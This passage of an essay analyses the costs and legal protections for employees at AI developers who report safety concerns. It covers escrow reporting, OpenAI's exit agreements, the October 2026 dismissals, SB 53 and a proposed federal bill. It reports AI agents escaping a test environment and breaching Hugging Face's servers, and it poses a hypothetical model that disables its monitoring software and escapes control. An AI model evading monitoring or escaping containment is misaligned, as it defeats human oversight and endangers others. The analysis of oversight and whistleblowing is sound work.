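If the university needed to be 60% sure before it acted, it would act on the open accusations but not on the matched reports. Students who understood this would have no reason to file, and the university would hear from fewer victims than before. If 40% were enough, every pair of victims would report through escrow.

This prediction probably makes escrow look worse than it is. Lee and Suen assume that filing is almost no burden, for liars as well as victims, but many people would hesitate to write a detailed false accusation even if nobody might ever read it. The result also depends on how often two people would independently lie about the same person. If a liar saw a 1% chance of another liar instead of 10%, two matched reports would raise the 25% suspicion to 91%. A university can also investigate before deciding on guilt, and a 50% probability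 of guilt is ample reason to do so.

If people know that it takes two reports to trigger an investigation, two colleagues with the same grudge can agree to file false ones. Matching accounts are weak evidence if the accusers could have prepared them together, so an investigator should check whether the accusers knew each other and whether each account contains details that can be confirmed separately. But a friendship between accusers is little evidence of collusion by itself, since real victims often confide in each other.

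### Choosing the trigger

A higher trigger makes coordinated lying harder, but it also leaves more true reports unread. Suppose each victim has a 30% chance of filing a report in escrow, independently of the others:

| Victims of the same person | Chance of release if two reports are needed | Chance of release if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 47% | 16% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

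Victims who expect no match may not bother to file, which would lower these chances further. Cheng and Hsiaw find that a holding tank can discourage reporting for this reason. It removes the fear of being the only accuser but, according to the Rotman School of Management's summary of their work, people may again be unsure whether a report will lead to action.

Offenders can also adapt to the escrow system. With a trigger of two, a manager who harasses only one person is safe from it, so he has a reason to stop at one victim, as in Pei and Strulovici's model. That would protect his other employees but leave the one victim without a remedy. Keith Hiatt, a human rights technologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also worried that Callisto could reinforce the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone believes them.

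Escrow does nothing for a person who is the only witness. If only one engineer knows that a manager falsified a safety test, her report will stay unread however serious the danger is. She would have to use a direct channel and accept the risk of retaliation. If the escrow system doesn't warn her of this, she may believe she has already reported the problem and delay using a direct channel.

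## What does speaking up cost inside an AI developer?

An engineer at an AI developer probably has far more money that depends on her employer than the shop and factory workers in most of the research do, but she could also find another job more easily. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers' staff about retaliation the way ECI has surveyed the general workforce. The evidence consists of contracts, open letters and disputed dismissals. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which may reflect the attention the company gets from journalists as much as its conduct.

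### Shares and exit agreements

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Employees who leave usually keep their vested shares and forfeit the rest. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares too.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused, or signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested shares. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed. The ban covered even criticism based on public facts, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

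Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He said the shares he was giving up were about 85% of his family's net worth, and journalists put their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He mentioned his refusal in an online comment in May, and the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements six days later.

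The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause, although Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had approved it. OpenAI then removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own agreements.

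OpenAI also told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested shares. This is only weak evidence that the threat was harmless. As in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys.

Kokotajlo's figures also show how far the expected loss can understate the deterrent. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, they had $2 million in total. A 20% chance of losing the shares is an expected loss of $340,000. But economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your wealth hurts equally whether you are rich or poor. On that assumption, the family should have been willing to pay about $630,000 to avoid the risk. This estimate ignores future earnings, which would make the loss easier to bear for a well-paid researcher.

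The 2024 changes protected only vested shares. A dismissed employee can still lose unvested shares, and little is publicly known about their value. Bullock and Arnold also note that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law, so other developers could still propose similar contracts. They argue that a broad confidentiality clause can discourage whistleblowers even if a court would refuse to enforce it. If the engineer sees a 20% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000 to defend, the clause adds $40,000 to her expected retaliation cost, even if she is sure to win.

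### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public about serious risks. They asked AI developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to create anonymous reporting channels, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks.

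OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and new safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

| Signatories | Gave their name | Stayed anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Neel Nanda, the one current employee who gave his name, worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The reporting inequality predicts this pattern, since current employees had a job and unvested shares to lose, but 13 people are too few to prove much.

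In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law by discouraging employees from going to regulators. Five US senators also wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the agreements. The commission hasn't announced any action.

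Former employees have continued to speak as a group. Twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Fortune reported that several, including Kokotajlo, also signed a later open letter. Acting together makes it harder to single anyone out, but these people had already left and could no longer be fired.

### Being identified and finding another job

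Many AI safety teams are small. OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven members when the company disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. If an anonymous report contained something that only those seven knew, a manager guessing at random would have a one-in-seven chance of naming the source. The chance would rise to one in two if the manager knew that only two of them had seen the relevant document.

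Foreign staff who are dismissed could also lose the right to stay in the country. There is no good evidence on how much this deters employees of AI developers from speaking up. Grittner and Johnson's findings on immigration enforcement come from farms, building sites and factories, and an AI researcher on a work visa probably has a better chance than those workers of finding another employer in time.

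The demand for AI researchers is the strongest reason to expect smaller losses. In January 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph, reportedly telling staff that he had engaged in "unethical conduct". OpenAI hired him straight away (Fortune, 2026). But Zoph was not a whistleblower, and OpenAI said it had been planning for several weeks to hire him.

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter are a closer comparison. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, while Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo run non-profits. Publicly criticising an AI developer evidently doesn't end every career in the field. But signing a letter about general principles is mild dissent, and an employer might be more wary of someone who had given confidential documents to a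 regulator.

The hypothetical engineer would lose $1.15 million if dismissed, including $1 million in shares. If she found a job in one month instead of six, her loss would fall by only $125,000. But if the new employer also gave her $800,000 in shares to replace those she forfeited, her loss would fall to $225,000. Her retaliation cost would then be $45,000 instead of $230,000. She would report if she valued action at about $183,000 or more, instead of $800,000. The cost of retaliation for AI staff therefore depends heavily on whether a competitor would compensate a known whistleblower for lost shares, and there is no data on this.

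| Factor | What is documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | One employee risked about 85% of his family's wealth | Many current staff would lose large unvested holdings |
| Confidentiality terms | OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024 | Broad terms still deter people, even if courts wouldn't enforce them |
| Small teams | One team had seven members | Managers can often guess the source |
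| Work visas | No direct evidence | Dismissal costs foreign staff more |
| A small professional world | Beri and Baker expect it to raise the loss | Other developers avoid known whistleblowers |
| Demand for skills | Several public critics have good jobs in the field | A new employer would replace lost shares |

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

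OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It called its investigation "thorough" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026) and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said publicly what each person did.

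Journalists have reported some details:

- At least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.
- OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. It found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.
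- The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

Both people leaking secrets and people who are careful about privacy might set messages to disappear. The bugging case gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to enforce its information rules strictly, whatever it thought of the researchers' views on safety.

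The researchers responded on 8 October with their own posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by critics of the company, includes Balesni's account of what OpenAI told him.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's response |
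|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between AI companies, board members and executives knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

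Korbak said the company gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. All three denied being the source of a September article about whether OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They said the article had harmed their work, which aimed to stop AI companies from building models whose reasoning people can't check. They said they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

The researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Balesni wrote in a post that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

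The two sides disagree partly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing policy as it went along. They might agree on much of what happened but not on whether it was misconduct. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the company's findings.

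It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers. The researchers describe their contact with outside groups as part of their work, and their letter doesn't identify any report that OpenAI punished them for making. If there was no such report, the dismissals could have been unfair without being retaliation. In any case, US law may not protect employees who share information with outside safety groups.

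OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said OpenAI had told him that a memo about security was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

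On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers" OpenAI had dismissed. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted a promise that it would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

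### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

An employee also has to consider whether a report will achieve anything. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. This account comes from a New York Times report of 29 September, whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

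The executives reportedly talked about the schedule in their answer and didn't dispute the concern. Colleagues who heard about it would probably lower their estimate of *p*, the chance that somebody acts on a report. If the engineer's estimate fell from 30% to 10%, she would report only if she valued action at $2.4 million or more, three times as much as before. Even if she were certain that nobody would retaliate, she would have to value action at $100,000 or more to justify the effort of reporting.

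There is no public sign that OpenAI punished the two employees for their emails. They later spoke to the newspaper without authorisation, which fits the usual pattern of insiders raising a concern externally only after an internal report has failed.

One episode can't show how often OpenAI acts on warnings. Journalists had a reason to look into this one because a serious breach followed. They would be less likely to hear about a warning that executives acted on, or one that turned out to be mistaken. But an employee deciding whether to report doesn't know the overall rate, and may judge the chances that executives will act on her warning by the cases in the news.

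### Why a disputed dismissal can deter others

OpenAI had already dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, early in the year. She had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February, and Tech Brew (2026) covered it afterward. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The timing alone doesn't show which account is right, since an executive who opposes a product can also face an unrelated complaint about her conduct.

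Colleagues have to draw conclusions from cases like this without knowing the facts. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that her company punishes people who report safety problems. She expects a 65% chance of retaliation if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which gives the overall 20% used so far. The company then dismisses several safety staff for reasons she can't check. If she thinks this is three times as likely at a company that punishes reports, her estimates change as follows:

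| | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company punishes reports | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that it would retaliate against her | 20% | 35% |
| Retaliation cost | $230,000 | $402,500 |
| Value of action needed before she reports | $800,000 | $1,375,000 |

Even if her colleagues were dismissed for leaking secrets, she becomes less willing to report, because what she can see is also consistent with retaliation. If the company showed her convincing evidence of a leak, she would have little reason to change her estimate of the risk of retaliation. But it might not be able to do so without exposing private messages, weakening its position in a lawsuit or revealing the secrets it was trying to protect.

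Unclear rules deter more kinds of communication. A researcher who knows that the company dismissed someone for sending out a model's design can avoid doing that and keep talking to outside auditors such as METR. If she knows only that the dismissal involved outside contacts, she may stop talking to auditors too. A company can legitimately deter staff from revealing trade secrets, but a vague explanation for a dismissal also discourages conversations the company has approved.

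It isn't possible to measure how strong this effect has been at OpenAI. The researchers say their former colleagues are afraid. The researchers may well know, but they are also a party to the dispute. Before the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, so at least that many were willing to take a position on a controversial subject. There is no similar count from after the dismissals.

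Even a full record of internal reports would be hard to interpret. If reports fell in October, the reason could be fear, or it could be that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models at around that time, which would have left staff with fewer problems to report. If reports rose, the Hugging Face breach might have made staff more alert, or the attention from Congress might have persuaded them that somebody would act. A researcher could compare OpenAI with other AI developers over the same months, but staff there had also heard about the dismissals and may have drawn conclusions about their own employers.

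### Resigning to warn the public

Some insiders avoid the risk of dismissal by leaving first. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote on social media that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and congressional leaders showed little urgency.

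Resigning to warn the public turns a possible loss into a certain one. Suppose the engineer values action at $1.5 million. Reporting internally has a 30% chance of success and a total expected cost of $240,000, so it is worth a net $210,000 to her. If she resigns, she can find another job first and lose no salary, but she forfeits $1 million in shares. Assuming her effort again costs $10,000, a public warning would need an 81% chance of success to be worth as much to her as the internal report.

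A new colleague with only $50,000 in shares, and otherwise the same prospects, would need just a 31% chance. Resignation is therefore much more realistic for someone who has little left to vest or who wants to leave anyway. But those people may not know the most. An employee with years of access to the company's safety tests could have far more to tell the public, but also a lot of unvested shares to lose. Some long-serving employees, though, will have sold enough shares to afford the loss.

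A warning is more believable when the person gave up money to make it, because people rarely pay to say something they think is false. But a sincere person can still be mistaken about the danger. The sacrifice is also slightly weaker evidence of sincerity if the person plans a career in campaigning, where publicity can be valuable.

Some of Coxon's colleagues gave the same warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. A general warning like this reveals no confidential information and accuses nobody of a particular failure, so it is probably safer than reporting that a manager falsified a test. Their openness is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat someone who made a specific accusation.

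Leaving also doesn't free a person to disclose everything. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him. A former employee in that position can tell the public she is worried but may not be able to show the evidence. She also loses access to the company's systems and meetings, so she won't see the next problem, and the company has one fewer insider who might report it.

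## Which disclosures by AI workers does the law protect?

An employee who reports a danger without resigning has to rely on the law if her employer retaliates. Whether the law helps her depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells, how strong her grounds must be, and what remedy she can get and how soon.

Staff at AI developers mostly depend on four sets of rules, one of which is still only a proposal:

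- Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report violations of the law.
- The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026. It protects some employees of companies that train very large AI models.
- The European Union's whistleblower directive, which since 2 August 2026 has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, under Article 87 of that act.
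- The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers.

Congress doesn't appear to have passed the federal bill by early December 2026. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it in committee. In June, its sponsors also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). If neither passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal. Three newer federal bills on AI safety would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so SB 53 would probably stay in force if they passed.

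These rules affect different terms of the reporting inequality, *pB* > *qL* + *k*. Rules about who is covered and what they may report mainly reduce *q*, because an employer risks more by punishing someone the law protects. The choice of recipient affects *p*, since some recipients can do more than others. A lower standard of belief reduces *k*, because the employee needs less evidence. Remedies reduce *L*, and those that are expensive for the employer also reduce *q*.

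| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of any law | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Violations of federal law, substantial dangers, security weaknesses |
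| Whom they may tell | Government agencies, or people in the company with authority | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority |
| Main remedies | Damages, early court orders | Early court orders, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Job back, double back pay, damages |

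### Who is covered

SB 53's main protections apply only to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone. A researcher who runs safety tests should qualify, but an engineer who maintains the data centre and happens to notice that a model has copied itself elsewhere probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

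An earlier version of the California bill had broader coverage, which the Institute for Law & AI called close to ideal because it included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Assembly was still amending the bill on 5 September 2025, 24 days before the governor signed it.

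The final text is broader in other ways. The earlier version protected reports of risks to more than 100 people, and the final one lowered that threshold to more than 50. The earlier version also banned company policies that prevented whistleblowing, but the final law bans such contracts too. The Institute for Law & AI had considered the omission of contracts serious after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. But these improvements help only people who qualify as covered employees, so the narrower definition of that term seems the more important change.

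There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. A very broad law could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who then "blows the whistle", or spread details that help someone build a dangerous system. A modest bill is also easier to pass, and the governor had vetoed a more ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, though two technology industry groups opposed the bill and three business groups wanted changes.

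However, the concern about secrets is a better reason to limit who can receive reports than to limit which employees are protected. The safety staff whom SB 53 covers already know some of the company's most sensitive information. Protecting a data-centre engineer as well would add little risk to secrets if she could report only to the attorney general.

The federal bill would cover contractors and former staff, but it leaves out many outside evaluators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, explain that a researcher at a testing organisation usually has a contract with that organisation, not with the AI developer. If she found that the developer had misreported her results, the bill might not protect her. A similar problem arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. According to two senators who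 wrote that protection, narrow readings of the law helped get more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

More outsiders may soon be in this position. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading AI developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

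### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations, but much of the conduct that worries AI staff is legal until it causes harm. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that a new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge to bring after a disaster, but an employee who reported the results beforehand couldn't be confident that the company had broken any law.

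SB 53 closes part of this gap. A covered employee may report a danger, even a lawful one, if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also take one of three forms: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would fall far below the financial threshold. A model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives might not qualify either, however many people it endangered, because help with conventional weapons isn't one of the three forms.

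SB 53 may help more people indirectly. It requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because breaking either rule is now illegal, any employee in California can report it under section 1102.5. In the cyberattack example, an employee who couldn't report the danger itself might be able to report that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run. But each company writes its own framework, so employees have fewer violations to report if the company commits to little.

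Protection under existing federal law also depends on finding a violation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of listed companies with AI products if their report concerns securities fraud. The OpenAI whistleblowers who went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2024 relied partly on this approach, arguing that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety promises. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that this theory perversely leaves staff unprotected if their company has made no such promises.

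The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the agency paid $60 million in rewards in fiscal 2025, far less than in previous years.

In Europe, the whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, has had an online tool for confidential reports since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but she would probably need American law to protect her job.

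The federal bill would protect workers who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would not protect reports of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Federal government employees are already protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use similar standards for private employees.

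This wording fits internal reports especially badly. An employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it has given the company no chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure to report. The problem is smaller because the bill requires her only to reasonably believe that the company has failed, not to prove it. Even so, removing the phrase would be simpler than leaving courts to interpret it.

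### One concern, three recipients

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in California builds software that monitors a new model during testing, and she finds that the model can switch the software off. The company plans to release the model on schedule. She thinks the model could escape the company's control, but she can't identify a law the company has broken.

She could tell her manager. Her monitoring work should make her a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her if she reasonably believes that an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't protect her if she expects only $100 million in damage, unless the release would violate the company's published framework or another part of SB 53. The federal bill would cover the smaller danger too, depending on how the argument about whether the company had responded was resolved.

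If she tells the state attorney general, the same tests apply. SB 53 exempts her report from California's public records law, which makes it harder for the company to find out who sent it. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million, but only for violations, and SB 53 doesn't let him stop a release that is dangerous but legal. He can investigate, as he did in October 2026 when he subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. He can also pass her report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

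The engineer should be careful about what she attaches. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A covered employee who sends technical details of a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected against dismissal but not clearly protected against a trade-secret claim. She should also check who receives the report, because the state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents but isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients.

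An outside evaluator such as METR might understand the problem best. But if an AI worker contacted one without permission, American law probably wouldn't protect her at all, and the company could dismiss and sue her.

To compare the three options, suppose she values action at $1.5 million. As before, reporting to her manager has a 30% chance of success and is worth a net $210,000 to her. Suppose she thinks the attorney general has a 20% chance of achieving anything, and that she faces only a 10% chance of retaliation because her name is harder to discover. If preparing the evidence costs $30,000, an external report is worth $155,000. If telling the evaluator carries a 40% chance of retaliation and the effort again costs $10,000, it would need a 45% chance of success to match telling her manager. That would be hard to reach, because an evaluator can confirm that a danger is real but usually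 can't stop the release.

### Should the law protect disclosure to outside groups?

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that disclosure to private safety organisations is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be. His statement, quoted by Nolan, was about California workers. Europe's rules are somewhat broader. The directive protects some disclosures to the public, and its introduction mentions civil society organisations as one possible channel for them. It is less clear that this would cover a private conversation with an evaluator.

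The main argument against Bullock's position is that the protected recipients may not understand the reports they receive. Wilson and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. An evaluator could quickly tell whether a report about a flaw in a model's monitoring is alarming or routine, but an official might not be able to, which lowers *p* however safe the employee is.

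But a regulator can get the expertise by hiring an evaluator and sharing the report under a duty of confidentiality, without letting each employee choose which private group should see the company's secrets. A law that protected disclosure to any group calling itself a safety organisation would be easy to abuse, because a competitor could fund such a group. So Bullock's view seems right as a general rule, provided governments actually obtain the expertise.

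The case for an exception is stronger where the evaluator already works with the developer. Gitau and colleagues want to protect people who report a problem if they have access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Lawmakers could use the same criterion to define a safe recipient for disclosures. An employee could then tell an approved evaluator about a falsified test without risking her job, and the evaluator would already have a duty to keep the information secret. However, developers might sign fewer agreements as a result.

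Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting public disclosure if reporting to the company or the government has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. This would help people like the OpenAI employees whose warnings executives reportedly set aside. It would also expose companies to disclosures by employees who wrongly think their warnings have failed, so the law would need to set how long employees must wait for an answer.

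### Reasonable belief and the burden of proof

All four sets of rules use the reasonable-belief standard, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that the model would escape. She needs facts that would lead a sensible person with her knowledge to the same conclusion, such as a log showing that the monitoring software stopped. A general fear that AI will become dangerous wouldn't be enough.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee needs only a sincere belief to use it. Protection from retaliation requires a reasonable belief, so an employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable could be entitled to use the channel and still lose a retaliation case.

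The burden of proof matters most when the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose a judge finds that her report contributed, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for mishandling documents. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only a probability above 50%, but would probably lose under the clear and convincing standard.

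California already used this rule for other whistleblowers, and the federal bill would apply it to AI workers nationally. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. That would help employees who can't see the company's internal messages, but it would also give someone who expects to be fired a reason to report first.

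Legal rights reduce the fear of retaliation only if employees know about them. In an anonymous survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee didn't know of any government channel and thought that using one would break a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, which should reduce *k*. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counts this requirement among the law's strengths, along with its protection of internal reports. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports he reviews, which should show whether anyone uses the law.

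### What a late remedy is worth

Compensation reduces *L* by what it is worth to the employee when she decides whether to report, which can be far less than the amount a court eventually awards. If she has a chance *m* of winning an amount *D* after *T* years, and values future money less by a rate *r* each year, the remedy is worth

*mD* / (1 + *r*)*ᵀ*

The case of John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at Boeing, shows how large *T* can be. According to Wilson and colleagues, OSHA's investigation took nearly four years, and another three passed before Barnett gave his deposition. He died before the case ended.

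If dismissed, the engineer would lose $150,000 in salary and $1 million in shares. If she discounts future money by 10% a year, partly because she has bills to pay while she waits, a 50% chance of full compensation after four years is worth about $393,000 to her, roughly a third of the amount she would lose.

| Remedy she expects if dismissed | Remaining loss *L* | Retaliation cost *qL* | *B* needed before she reports |
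|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,150,000 | $230,000 | $800,000 |
| Full compensation after four years, certain | $365,000 | $73,000 | $276,000 |
| Full compensation after four years, 50% chance | $757,000 | $151,000 | $538,000 |
| Double back pay but no shares after four years, 50% chance | $1,048,000 | $210,000 | $732,000 |
| Job and shares back after two months, 50% chance | $600,000 | $120,000 | $433,000 |

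Double back pay barely changes her decision if she can't recover the shares. Even if the interest added by the federal bill fully made up for the delay, she would still need to value action at $700,000. The bill also provides for compensatory damages, which could include shares, but Gitau and colleagues say that courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity. For well-paid AI staff, naming equity in the bill would probably matter more than doubling back pay.

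Getting the job back quickly is worth more to her than the same chance of full compensation four years later. SB 53 lets a court issue a temporary order once it has reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The table applies only if she eventually wins. If she loses, the company can dismiss her again, but she will have earned her salary in the meantime. An early order is especially valuable to someone on a work visa, who might otherwise have to leave the country long before a trial.

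The federal bill would let employees go to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't decided their case within 180 days. Someone in Barnett's position could have gone to court after about six months instead of waiting four years, but a trial could still take years. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding early court orders like California's.

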